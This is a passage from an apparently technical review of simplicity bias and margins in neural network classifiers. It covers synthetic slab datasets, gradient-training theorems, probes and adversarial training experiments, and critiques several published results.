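Results at a single budget can also be misleading. Scionis and colleagues found that moving away from the standard ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 shifted 17 defences at least five places in the ranking. Reporting the smallest distance with the full curve is safer.

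The randomisation tests give each slab coordinate only values that occur in the data, but an attacker can move it into the empty space between slabs. A network might ignore the slabs on real examples and still respond to those in-between values, and its boundary could then be closer than |x₁ − t|.

For small networks, exact verification can close this gap. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) assign a 0-or-1 variable to each ReLU unit that could switch on or off within the allowed perturbations. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear. A solver searches the possible combinations until it finds the smallest perturbation that changes the answer or proves that none exists within the budget. For one MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the method found a successful perturbation for 4.38% of test images and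 proved that none existed for the rest. A network with 100 hidden units needs at most 100 of these variables, so computing exact margins on LMS-5 looks feasible for the smaller networks that Shah and colleagues trained. Large networks can take too long to verify completely.

### One perturbation for many inputs

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that alters a classifier's answer on many inputs. If networks depend only on S, such perturbations should change S and little else. Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations under the ℓ2 norm and measured how much of the budget went to the simple feature:

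| Dataset | Simple feature | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | Linear coordinate | 99.6% |
| MS-(5,7) | 5-slab coordinate | 99.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit pixels | 99.3% |

For comparison, a perturbation spread evenly over 50 coordinates would put 2% of its squared length on each. The MNIST-CIFAR figure is for DenseNet121, where the perturbation changed only a few pixels in the digit half.

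The perturbations were also essentially the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on the same synthetic data. Researchers had already observed that perturbations computed for one network often fool another. Shah and colleagues propose that simplicity bias explains this, because the same feature is simplest for different networks. The experiment supports this explanation for data in which one feature is clearly the simplest.

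The geometry of S determines how many errors a universal perturbation can cause. On LMS-5, lowering the linear coordinate pushes positive examples towards the boundary and negative ones away from it. One fixed perturbation can therefore cause errors on only one of the two classes, so it cannot push accuracy below 50%. A shift of about 0.55 is needed to misclassify half of that class. On MS-(5,7), a shift of 0.44 along the 5-slab coordinate moves each slab onto its neighbour of the opposite class, except the slab at the far end. That slab holds about one example in 16, so a network that uses only this coordinate would be wrong on about 94% of examples.

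These shifts are several times larger than the margin of 0.1, so universal perturbations measure a network's margin poorly, though they are good evidence of which feature it uses. Measuring the margin requires a separate search for each example.

### What the tests can miss

The randomisation tests are clearest when a network depends entirely on one feature, and intermediate results are harder to interpret. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) uses the MNIST-CIFAR test to compare networks. A network that has learned more complex features should lose less accuracy when the digits are randomised and more when the photographs are randomised. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) instead measures how much a classifier's use of features differs from an optimal classifier's. For LMS-5, an obvious reference for such a comparison is the widest-margin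 classifier, which relies on all 50 coordinates.

Replacing S with a conflicting value can also hide weak reliance on other features, because S may outweigh them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* took a network pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection and trained it to tell waterbirds from landbirds on images where the background always matched the bird. When background and bird conflicted, accuracy fell to 38.4% on the worst-affected group. On a plain grey background, it was 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on its predictions.

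On LMS-5, the equivalent test is to set the linear coordinate to the threshold t, where it favours neither class. Accuracy above 50% would show that the slabs have some influence. Such inputs never occur in the data, so this test should only supplement randomisation.

Randomisation also requires the experimenter to know what to randomise. Even on MNIST-CIFAR, the test identifies only which half of the image the network uses. A network might distinguish zeros from ones by their shape, by the number of white pixels or by a few pixels near the centre, and randomising the whole digit removes all of these cues.

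A network can contain information that has no effect on its answers. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a feature from the network's internal activity. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* tests this on images that pair an easy digit (zero or one) with a harder one (seven or nine). In training, each easy digit always appeared with the same harder digit, and the network then got 0% right on the worst-affected group of mismatched images. A probe on its last convolutional layer still recovered the harder digit with 99% accuracy. General-purpose digit detectors could explain part of this accuracy, but a probe on a network trained only on the easy digits reached just 92%.

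MNIST-CIFAR provides much less evidence of hidden information. With perfectly matched halves, the probe did about as well as a baseline probe, which reached 61.4% on a network never trained on the photographs. Yunis got 65.1% from the middle layers of an ensemble of five networks that relied mainly on the digits, but cautioned that this was probably inflated because the probe was nearly as powerful as the original network. A probe result therefore has to be compared with a baseline before it can count as evidence of what the network learned in training.

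*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) tracked this information during training on a ten-class version. Probes recovered the photograph's class with at most about 45% accuracy, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Probe accuracy fell by about eight percentage points between passes 64 and 256 through the data. When the researchers removed the penalty on large probe weights, accuracy no longer fell, but the probe needed weights about 50 times larger. The information apparently remained but became faint relative to the digit features.

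Such information does not increase the margin as long as the output does not depend on it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes the same distinction between whether a network represents a cue and whether changing the cue alters its prediction. The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. Retraining the last layer may be enough to make a network use complex features it already represents, but if it doesn't represent them, the earlier layers have to learn them first.

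## Why gradient training settles on the simplest feature

Networks trained on LMS-5 ignored slab coordinates that they could learn when the linear coordinate was absent. To explain why, Shah and colleagues analysed Linear-Slab-Noise (LSN), a dataset simple enough that they could calculate the gradients by hand. They proved that a network trained on LSN comes to depend almost entirely on the linear coordinate. Later theorems cover other data and longer training, and their conclusions differ on when the preference for simple features ends.

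### Pushes that cancel

Each LSN example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d coordinates:

- x₁ equals y (the linear coordinate).
- x₂ is +1 or −1 at random if y = +1, and 0 if y = −1 (the slab coordinate).
- x₃ to x_d are Gaussian noise, unrelated to the label.

Apart from the noise, positive examples lie at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and negative examples lie at (−1, 0). Separating the classes takes one threshold on x₁ or two on x₂.

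The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units and no offsets:

f(x) = v_1·ReLU(w_1·x) + … + v_k·ReLU(w_k·x)

Each output weight v_j stays at its random starting value of 1/√k or −1/√k. Training changes only the vectors w_j, which start small. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which drops to zero for an example once its correct-class score reaches 1. Early in training every score is near zero, so every example affects the weights.

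An example x changes w_j only if w_j·x is positive, which means unit j is on. The change is then proportional to v_j·y·x, so the change in each coordinate of w_j depends on the average of y times that coordinate of x, taken over the examples that turn the unit on.

For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is 1 for every example of either class. Every example that switches the unit on therefore moves its linear weight in the same direction. At first the noise coordinates determine whether a unit is on, and it responds to about half of each class. Once its linear weight has grown, it responds to nearly all of one class and almost none of the other. Either way it responds to half of all examples, so with step size η the expected change per step stays close to

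η·v_j / 2

For the slab coordinate, y·x₂ is 0 for negative examples, +1 for half of the positive ones and −1 for the other half. The expected change is

(η·v_j / 4) × (P₊ − P₋)

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the unit is on for a positive example with x₂ = +1 and with x₂ = −1. If the slab weight is zero, the two probabilities are equal and the pushes cancel exactly. A small slab weight makes them differ slightly. That difference nearly vanishes as the linear weight grows, because the unit then responds to both kinds of positive example or to neither.

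With η = 0.1, for example, each linear weight changes by 0.05·v_j per step. The correct-class score rises by η/4, or 0.025, per step and reaches 1 after about 40 steps. By then the linear weights are about 2/√k in size, and the slab weights are still tiny.

According to the theorem, with high probability the trained network has a test error that shrinks polynomially in d, linear weights close to 2/√k, and slab weights of at most order 1/(√(dk)·log d). The linear weights are therefore larger than the slab weights by a factor of at least order √d. Although the slab coordinate predicts the label perfectly, its weight is no larger in order of magnitude than a typical noise coordinate's. The theorem also covers very wide networks, with k up to roughly d²/log d units.

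### How far the theorem reaches

The proof covers a constant number of training steps, each on a fresh batch of examples. It ends just before the scores reach 1, while every example still has a nonzero loss, and does not cover later training.

With the logistic loss, training would continue indefinitely, and Lyu and Li's result suggests that the network would move towards meeting the first-order conditions for a maximal normalised output margin. On the two informative coordinates, the straight solution f(x) = x₁ has the largest normalised output margin that a network of this kind can reach. One unit pointing along x₁ gives both kinds of positive example the same score. Two units, each pointing at one kind, would need about 1.41 times as much total weight to produce that score. Longer training therefore wouldn't necessarily make the network use the slab coordinate.

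The theorem is much weaker evidence about the input margin. The boundary x₁ = 0 is at distance 1 from all three points. The closest points of opposite class are √5 apart, so the best possible boundary has a margin of √5/2, or about 1.12. Relying exclusively on the linear coordinate gives a margin only 11% below the best possible here, compared with 86% below on LMS-5.

The network in the theorem could not avoid even this small loss. It has no offsets, so if it ignores the noise, its score at (0, 0) is always zero and its boundary passes through that point. The negative examples at (−1, 0) are exactly 1 away from (0, 0), so the linear solution already has the widest margin available to this network on the informative coordinates. The wider boundary, 2x₁ + |x₂| = 0.5, requires an offset to produce the constant 0.5.

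The missing offsets also put the slab feature at a disadvantage. On the slab coordinate alone, negative examples have a value of zero and so get a score of zero. The network cannot label them negative unless it uses the noise coordinates as a makeshift offset. On LMS-5, by contrast, networks could learn the slabs alone.

Shah and colleagues add that their result holds even when the gap on the linear coordinate is much narrower than the gap on the slab coordinate. If the linear values were ±0.1 instead of ±1, the straight boundary's margin would be 0.1 and the best boundary's about 0.51. The loss of margin would then be large, but only for a network with offsets.

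The proof also requires the number of dimensions, d, to be at least exp((8c_n/η)²), where η is the step size and c_n is a constant greater than 14. With a step size of 1, d must exceed 10^5,500, so the theorem by itself guarantees nothing about a network anyone could train. Constants this large usually reflect how the proof was done more than the real limits of an effect, and the experiments found the same behaviour with 50 dimensions.

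One part of the proof also appears to need repair, because its bound on the growth of the slab weights assumes that the linear weights are already large, which is false at the first gradient step. Recalculating that step gives slab weights of order 1/√(dk), up to logarithmic factors. This exceeds the stated bound, but the gap of order √d remains, up to the same factors.

A more serious limit is that the argument explains only why trained networks use a feature that correlates linearly with the label rather than one that doesn't. The pushes on x₂ cancel because the slab coordinate has no linear correlation with the label among the positive examples that activate a unit. On MS-(5,7), all the class averages are zero, so the early pushes cancel for the 5-slab feature as well as for the 7-slab ones. Networks still used the 5-slab feature, and the LSN theorem doesn't explain why.

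### Straight boundaries that last for ever

Lyu and colleagues followed training to its limit in networks with one hidden layer of Leaky ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by a constant α between 0 and 1. They used the logistic loss, very small starting weights and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Their main theorem concerns data that a straight boundary through the origin can separate and that is symmetric, meaning that for every training input x, the set also contains −x with the opposite label. On such data, every network with the largest possible normalised output margin computes a linear function. To see why, take any unit with output weight a and input weights w, and replace it with a suitably rescaled pair, one with weights a and w and the other with −a and −w. On symmetric data this does not reduce the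 normalised output margin. The pair computes a linear function, because the Leaky ReLU φ satisfies

φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)·z

Gradient flow reaches this linear solution in three phases. First, while the weights are close to zero, the units barely affect one another, and each turns towards the average of y·x over the training set or towards the opposite direction. Units that point the same way then behave like a single unit, so the network acts like one with two units. Finally, those two directions converge to the straight boundary with the widest margin. If the starting weights are small enough, a network with m units reaches this outcome with probability at least 1 − 2^−(m−1), or about 99.8% with ten units.

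The result is stronger than Lyu and Li's general theorem, which also allows training to end at a bent boundary. Lyu and colleagues described a symmetric dataset on which a bent solution meets the first-order conditions despite having a smaller normalised output margin. They could rule out such solutions only by following training from the start.

On symmetric data, the simplest classifier also has the largest normalised output margin, and it stays linear with longer training. This cannot explain the results on LSN or LMS-5, because neither dataset is symmetric. Negating the LSN example (1, 1) gives (−1, −1), which never occurs in the dataset. Negating an LMS-5 example reverses the class indicated by its linear coordinate, but every slab coordinate stays in a slab of the original class.

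### Three extra points

Without symmetry, the straight solution can be far from optimal. Lyu and colleagues showed that adding three points to any linearly separable dataset can lead training to a straight boundary with a suboptimal normalised output margin. Let w* be the unit vector perpendicular to the widest-margin straight boundary of the original data, and let u be any unit vector perpendicular to w*. The three new points are all positive:

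- H·w*
- ε·w* + K·u
- ε·w* − K·u

When H and K are large enough and ε is small enough, gradient flow from small enough initial weights converges to ½·φ(w*·x) with probability at least 1 − 2^−m over the random initialization. This function has a straight decision boundary.

For example, suppose the original data consist of a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0), so w* points along the first axis. With H = 1,000, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the new positive examples are at (1000, 0), (0.1, 10) and (0.1, −10).

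The distant point at (1000, 0) dominates the early gradients and aligns the units with the first axis. The other two new points then push the second weight in opposite directions and cancel out, as happens for the slab coordinate in LSN. The resulting boundary, x₁ = 0, passes within 0.1 of those two points.

A bent boundary does much better. The network can represent the score x₁ + 0.09·|x₂| with four units, and its boundary keeps a distance of almost 1 from every example:

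| Boundary | Input margin (ℓ2) | Normalised output margin (α = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, x₁ = 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Bent, x₁ + 0.09·\|x₂\| = 0 | 0.996 | 0.30 |

The theorem concerns only the normalised output margin, but in this example the input margin also shrinks, by a factor of ten. Part of that loss again comes from the missing offsets, since a straight boundary shifted to the left would have a margin of 0.55. The bent boundary would still be nearly twice as far from the data as the shifted straight one.

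This construction is better evidence than the LSN theorem that simplicity bias causes small margins. The network can represent a boundary with a much wider margin, but it converges to the straight boundary even with unlimited training. The weakness is that the three points are extreme outliers placed to produce this outcome. The result proves that training can waste most of the available margin, but not how often that happens on ordinary data.

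### When no straight boundary works

When no straight boundary separates the classes, training cannot settle on one. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* extends the analysis of the early phases of training to almost any dataset with two classes. While the weights are small, the loss is approximately linear in the scores, and each unit evolves approximately independently of the others. The unit's direction depends on a function G, which measures how strongly a unit pointing in a given direction would correlate with the labels.

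The units that point towards the largest positive or negative values of G grow fastest. Because growth is exponential, all other units soon become negligible. The number of directions that matter depends on the data, not the network's width, so a network with thousands of units behaves like one with a few. This holds until the weights reach an ordinary size.

In this theory, a network is simple if its units share a few directions, so a feature that needs several linear pieces can still count as simple. Boundaries with many pieces, such as the widest-margin boundary on LMS-5, generally require units that respond to many combinations of coordinates.

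For the later phase, the paper considers an XOR pattern in which positive examples cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), negative examples cluster around (0, 1) and (0, −1), and all other coordinates are uninformative. Early training concentrates the network on four directions, one for each cluster. If a network with just four units converges as expected, then in a wide network trained indefinitely, everything else becomes negligible relative to these four directions. The four-unit convergence is an assumption, although simulations support it. In a test with 4,096 units, nearly all the units aligned with the four predicted directions. The same happened when the clusters were not at right angles to one another.

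Longer training thus strengthens the bias in this setting. This agrees with the ten-class image experiment described earlier, in which information about the photographs decreased late in training.

But here the simple solution doesn't reduce the margin. If the four clusters are very tight, the boundary runs along the diagonals, about 0.71 from each cluster. The nearest clusters of opposite class are 1.41 apart, so no boundary can have a larger margin.

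### Explanations that don't depend on gradients

In all of these theorems, the bias comes from gradients early in training. That may be only part of the cause. A rival explanation is the volume hypothesis.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises work in which optimisers that use no gradients also favoured simple solutions. The proposed reason is that simple solutions occupy orders of magnitude more of the space of possible weights than complex ones, so almost any search is likely to find one. If so, changing the gradients might weaken the bias without removing it.

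The compression account of Marty and colleagues leaves out the mechanics of training altogether. As described earlier, it treats the network as choosing the shortest combined description of a rule and the labels that the rule fails to predict. For N training examples, the expected length is

L + N·D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictor. A complex rule has a larger L but may have a smaller D. It becomes the better choice once N exceeds

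(L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

If a complex rule takes 20,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but saves 0.1 bits per example, the learner switches to the complex rule at 200,000 examples. The learner never switches if the simple rule already predicts every label, because the complex rule then saves no bits per example or uses more.

To estimate L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on one feature at a time, using increasingly large datasets. They added up the extra prediction error on new examples before the network had fully learned the feature. By this measure, which differs from counting linear pieces, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

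Experiments tested the predictions on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. Each image also had a colour that partly predicted the label and a small watermark in its rightmost column. In one set of experiments, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and switched to the digit's shape as the dataset grew. In another, they switched from the shape to the watermarks, which predicted the label better but required learning many arbitrary patterns.

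Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually rather than abruptly as the theory predicts. The high correlation is less surprising because both quantities depend on how many examples a network needs to learn each feature. Still, L came from networks trained on single features, and it correctly predicted what happened when the features competed. The account covers only rules that use separate features, so it explains little about classifiers that combine many of them, such as the widest-margin classifier on LMS-5.

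### Whether more data or longer training ends the bias

Training on more data can keep a network close to a simple solution. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove this in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* for regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class, with targets generated from a linear rule plus random noise. With more than about d³·log d examples and small starting weights, a network of any width stays close to the best linear fit however long it trains. Even a network with enough units to fit the noise never does so.

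Early alignment is again the reason. With few examples, random variation in the data creates many directions that units can turn towards. As the dataset grows, the gradients approach their expected values, and only a few directions remain. Boursier and Flammarion trained networks of 10,000 units on inputs with five coordinates and found that this change happened at around 3,000 examples. With 500 examples, 69% of the units had a cosine similarity below 0.9 with the best linear fit, while with 5,000 examples, 91% pointed along it.

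The accounts can be compared on both questions:

| Account | Setting | Effect of more data | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | LSN, a constant number of steps | Slab gradients cancel more exactly | Not covered |
| Lyu and colleagues | Symmetric data, or data with the three added points | Not covered | The boundary ends up straight |
| *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* | XOR pattern | Not covered | Strengthens the bias |
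| Boursier and Flammarion | Regression on a linear rule plus noise | Strengthens the bias | No effect above the threshold |
| Marty and colleagues | Competing features | Ends the bias if the complex feature predicts better | Not covered |

The accounts disagree less than they seem to. In the regression theorem, the simple rule is the true one, and a more complex function would only fit noise. The compression account would also predict a linear solution there, since fitting noise saves no bits on new examples. The accounts also agree on LMS-5, where a larger dataset does not favor switching to a more complex feature.

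The early-alignment and compression accounts predict different results when the simple feature makes mistakes that a complex one could correct, as the slabs could on noisy LMS-7. If early alignment determines which feature the network learns, more data should not help it learn the slabs, because more data only makes the gradients on the slabs cancel more exactly. The compression account predicts that the network will learn the slabs if the dataset is large enough.

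A rough calculation gives the number of examples by which the switch should happen. Networks trained only on the slabs learned them from 40,000 examples. If encoding each label with the network's predictions before that point takes at most one bit on average, as with random guessing, then the slabs take at most about 40,000 bits to describe. Using them saves 0.1 bits per example, so the switch should happen by about 400,000 examples, ten times as many as Shah and colleagues used. Training on a million examples and then randomising the linear coordinate would test this. If accuracy still fell to 50%, the compression account would be wrong about this dataset.

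The effect of longer training is harder to predict from theory, because most of these theorems assume gradient flow, while real training uses small random batches. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites a result in which mini-batch training shrinks the first-layer weights of irrelevant inputs, whereas full-batch gradient descent needs an explicit penalty to do so. If training treats the slabs as irrelevant once the linear coordinate explains every label, longer mini-batch training could erase the network's small remaining response to them. Gradient starvation could also limit how much the network learns from the slabs, because features learned early remove the errors that would drive learning of the others.

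Even a switch to complex features would not guarantee a wide margin. On unperturbed data, a boundary 0.1 from the nearest example and one 0.71 away predict the same labels, so the wider boundary doesn't reduce the bits needed to encode the labels and may itself take more bits to describe. Training on perturbed examples changes this. On LMS-5, once perturbations along the linear coordinate can exceed 0.1, that coordinate alone no longer predicts every label, and using the slabs can correct the resulting errors.

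## Trying to widen the margin with adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a network to inputs that an attack has already altered. In ordinary training, gradient descent lowers the average loss on the data. In adversarial training, it lowers the average of the worst loss within a budget ε:

average over (x, y) of max loss(f(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If a network classifies every training example correctly under every perturbation of size ε or less, its margin on those examples is at least ε. Adversarial training would remove the problem described so far if it achieved this for an ε close to the best possible margin, but it hasn't done so on synthetic data with slab features.

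### The procedure and the choice of budget

Finding the exact worst perturbation at every training step would take far too long, so Shah and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This is a gradient attack like the one described earlier, except that it shrinks the perturbation back to size ε whenever a step makes it larger than ε. For each batch of examples, they run 40 PGD steps and then update the weights on the perturbed inputs, keeping the original labels. Each weight update takes about 40 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

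The choice of ε determines whether adversarial training encourages the network to use complex features. On LMS-5, the informative values of ε lie between 0.1 and 0.71, because the linear coordinate is enough below 0.1 and the best possible margin is 0.71.

Adversarial training with a budget just above 0.1 only weakly pushes the network to learn the slabs. At a budget of 0.2, a network that uses only the linear coordinate still has a robust accuracy of 89%. The other 11% of examples play much the same role as the noisy 10% in noisy LMS-7, where networks didn't learn the slabs to correct the corresponding test errors. If training at 0.2 changes nothing, larger budgets are still worth trying.

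A single budget also treats all examples alike, although some lie much closer to the other class than others. *MMA Training* (2018) sets ε for each example from its current distance to the boundary, and shows that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point increases this distance. Other methods include an estimate of the margin in the loss. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) compared the components of a simple method of this kind with those of a more elaborate one, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, to find which contribute most to robustness.

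### Fragile simple features and robust complex ones

For their main test of adversarial training, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, AdvMS-(5,7), in which the simple features are also the fragile ones. It has ten 5-slab coordinates with a half-gap of 0.05 and ten 7-slab coordinates with a half-gap of 0.15. Each coordinate predicts the label perfectly. S now stands for the ten 5-slabs and S^c for the ten 7-slabs.

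The wide gaps in the 7-slabs leave each slab less than 0.03 wide, so a 7-slab coordinate is always close to one of seven values, about 0.33 apart. The 5-slabs are 0.32 wide with gaps of only 0.1. The 7-slab coordinates also have a slightly larger variance, about 0.22 against 0.19 for the 5-slabs. So the obvious differences favour the 7-slabs, apart from the number of linear pieces.

Shah and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 6,000 examples for 4,000 passes through the data. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 1,000 passes. They tried ℓ2 perturbation budgets up to 0.62, which they give as the best margin on this dataset, compared with 0.30 for the 5-slabs alone. Under ordinary training, a network of width 1,000 can learn the 7-slabs to 100% test accuracy from the same number of examples.

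Adversarially trained networks with 200 units per layer reached 100% ordinary and robust accuracy at budgets up to 0.1. At 0.2 and above, both accuracies were 50%, no better than guessing. Networks with 1,000 units per layer succeeded up to 0.25 but fell to 50% at 0.30 and above. Increasing the width to 2,000 units brought no improvement.

The successful networks had combined several 5-slabs. Randomising all ten 5-slabs cut their accuracy to 50%, while randomising the 7-slabs had no effect. Adversarial training thus widened the margin well beyond the 0.05 that one 5-slab guarantees, but it did so by making the networks use a larger number of simple features.

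The result at 0.25 is the most informative, because a network that used only the 7-slabs could withstand any perturbation up to 0.15 × √10, or 0.47, on every input. The 5-slabs guarantee only 0.16. The networks still relied on the simpler features, which have the smaller margin, even though the training objective rewarded robustness.

### Where the reported margins come from

The margins of 0.30 and 0.62 do not follow from the half-gaps. For the ten 5-slabs, the formula used earlier gives

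√(10 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.16

and for all twenty coordinates it gives

√(10 × 0.05² + 10 × 0.15²) = 0.50

These values cover every input that the sampler could produce, and a finite sample leaves room for wider margins, as on LMS-5. A rough estimate, based on the expected number of opposite pairs within a given distance, puts the margins for 6,000 examples above the reported ones:

| Features used | Best margin, all possible inputs | Estimated best margin, 6,000 examples | Reported margin |
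|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 5-slabs | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| All twenty | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The reported figures would fit a sample of a few hundred thousand examples better than one of 6,000. Anyone who needs exact thresholds should recompute the distances or check the calculation in the notebook 05_effect_of_adversarial_training, which is in the code that Shah and colleagues published.

The difference matters because Shah and colleagues use 0.30 as the budget above which a perfectly robust network must use the 7-slabs. If 0.16 were the relevant limit, the networks of width 1,000 could not have reached 100% robust accuracy at 0.25 with 5-slabs alone, except on a finite sample. For example, if a network adds up the signed distances to the nearest threshold on the ten 5-slabs, fewer than one example in a thousand is close enough to the boundary to be at risk at a budget of 0.25, which would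 look like 100% in any ordinary test.

The same calculation shows how such a network would do at larger budgets:

| ℓ2 budget | Robust accuracy, ten 5-slabs added up | Robust accuracy, all twenty features | Reported result, width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.30 | over 99% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.35 | about 94% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.40 | about 73% | 100% | 50% |

### Bias or failed optimisation

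Simplicity bias alone would make robust accuracy decline gradually as the budget grows, as in the second column of the table, rather than drop from 100% to 50% between 0.25 and 0.30. A network that kept relying on 5-slabs could still get over 99% of examples right at 0.30, so the collapsed networks had failed to learn even the simple solution.

The narrower networks, with 200 units per layer, collapsed at a budget of 0.2, where the wider ones succeeded using 5-slabs alone. Too little capacity is an unlikely cause, because a single hidden layer of 82 ReLU units can compute the weighted sum of signed distances over all twenty coordinates. The extra width probably made the solution easier to find. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to "optimization-related issues".

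When adversarial training fails under a large attack budget, the likely cause is a collapse towards a constant classifier. A network that outputs zero for every input has a logistic loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the attacker does. A half-trained network with poorly formed thresholds has a higher loss under such a budget, because the attack can push most examples to the wrong side. Gradient descent can then lower the loss by shrinking the output towards zero, where little gradient is left to learn from. Similarly, *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* found that deep networks had enough capacity to memorise adversarial examples with completely random labels, but some adversarial training algorithms failed to converge on that task.

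The experiment therefore provides evidence of simplicity bias at budgets up to 0.25, where the networks could ignore the 7-slabs. It provides almost no evidence about what a network does at budgets where it needs them, because no network trained successfully there. Three further experiments would help.

The simplest test is a control that removes the 5-slabs, or replaces them with noise, and trains networks adversarially on the 7-slabs alone at a budget of 0.3. A classifier that uses the 7-slabs can be perfectly robust at that budget, so if networks still collapse, simpler features cannot be the reason. The existing control, in which networks learned the 7-slabs, doesn't cover this case because it used ordinary training.

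The next experiment starts training at a budget of 0.1 and raises it slowly to 0.5. At each stage the network begins with features that worked for a slightly smaller budget, which should keep it away from the constant solution. If its robust accuracy then follows the declining column in the table, and randomising the 7-slabs still has no effect, simplicity bias limits the margin. If its robust accuracy stays near 100% up to 0.5, the network has learned to use the 7-slabs, and the original failure was an optimisation failure. A collapse partway through would not distinguish between these explanations. The per-example budgets of *MMA Training* might serve the same purpose as the gradual increase, since they are small while the margins are small and grow with them.

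Adversarial training at 0.4 on the full dataset could also start from a network trained only on the 7-slabs. This would test whether the robust solution is stable once learned. If the network stays robust, gradient descent can keep this solution even though it cannot find it from a random start. If the network drifts towards the 5-slabs and loses accuracy, simplicity bias is strong enough to undo a solution that already works. Shah and colleagues tried starting from slab-trained weights, but only with ordinary training.

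### Digits and photographs under attack

Adversarial training appears to succeed on MNIST-CIFAR. Shah and colleagues trained three image classifiers with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 and compared them with ordinarily trained versions. Both versions of each classifier were at least 99.9% accurate on unperturbed test images.

| Network | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | "CIFAR10-randomized" accuracy, ordinary / adversarial |
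|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.0% | 99.1% | 49.3% / 49.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.0% | 98.1% | 49.4% / 50.1% |
| ResNet50 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 50.1% / 49.9% |

Shah and colleagues conclude from the last column that the networks still ignore the photographs. Taken literally, the numbers would mean that the networks do use them, since randomising a feature that a network ignores leaves its accuracy unchanged.

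The column is probably mislabelled and gives results for randomised *digits*. The entries for ordinary training support this, because the randomisation tests described earlier showed that these networks rely on the digits when trained ordinarily.

If the column does describe randomised digits, it is weaker evidence than the text suggests, because the digit may merely outweigh the photograph, as in the earlier 3a + b example. Establishing that adversarially trained networks ignore the photographs requires randomising the photographs and comparing the scores. Yunis repeats the original conclusion in a summary of earlier work, which is not a separate test.

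A larger problem is that an attacker with a budget of 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, can turn any photograph whose values all lie between 0.2 and 0.8 into a uniform grey rectangle. Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, or about 0.03. Yang and colleagues' measurements of the distances between classes also suggest that a perturbation of 0.11 is enough to make some photographs of different classes identical, compared with 0.37 for digits.

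At a budget of 0.3, the digits can still be classified correctly under attack, but many photographs cannot. Adversarial training could therefore lead a network to ignore the photographs even if it had no bias towards simple features. Using the photographs would also add little, because the digits alone already bring robust accuracy to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues argue that simplicity bias keeps these networks from the best possible robust accuracy, but the shortfall is at most two percentage points, which ordinary imperfections in training could explain.

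A fairer test would give each half of the image its own budget. With a budget of 0.5 on the digit, the attacker can erase it by setting every pixel to mid-grey. With a budget of 8/255 on the photograph, most of what distinguishes cars from trucks remains. Only a network that uses the photograph could then do better than chance under attack. If adversarial training failed here but succeeded on the photographs alone, simplicity bias would explain the failure much better than it explains the published result. The experimenter should raise the digit budget gradually here too, to avoid the collapse seen on AdvMS-(5,7).

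### When adversarial training does change the features

Adversarial training has changed what networks learn on another kind of synthetic data. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied inputs drawn from k clusters. Each cluster has a centre μ_j, a vector of length √d in d dimensions, and the centres are at right angles to one another. Each input is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster plus Gaussian noise. Some clusters belong to the positive class, such as cats, dogs and horses, and the rest belong to the negative class, such as cars and ships.

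In LMS-5, each input contains all the features. Here each input contains only one, the centre of its cluster, so a classifier has to recognise every cluster to be accurate. The margin depends on whether the network recognises the clusters separately.

A network can get the right answers by averaging. It needs only two units, one for each class:

f(x) = ReLU(Σ₊ μ_j·x) − ReLU(Σ₋ μ_j·x)

The first sum runs over the positive centres and the second over the negative ones. An input from a positive cluster activates the first unit strongly through its own centre, and the other centres contribute almost nothing. But an attacker can change the score through all k terms by subtracting a little of every positive centre and adding a little of every negative one, even though k − 1 of those features were not in the input.

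For ten clusters split evenly between the classes and 3,072 dimensions, the values in the experiments, the cost of this attack is easy to work out. Ignoring the noise, the score at a positive centre is d. The attack direction changes the score by √(kd) per unit of length, so the distance to the boundary is

d / √(kd) = √(d/k) ≈ 17.5

Two centres are √(2d) ≈ 78.4 apart, so the best possible distance is half of that, or 39.2. A network reaches it by giving each cluster its own unit, with a threshold so that the unit responds only when an input clearly resembles that cluster. Small amounts of the other centres then have no effect. Li and colleagues call this feature decoupling.

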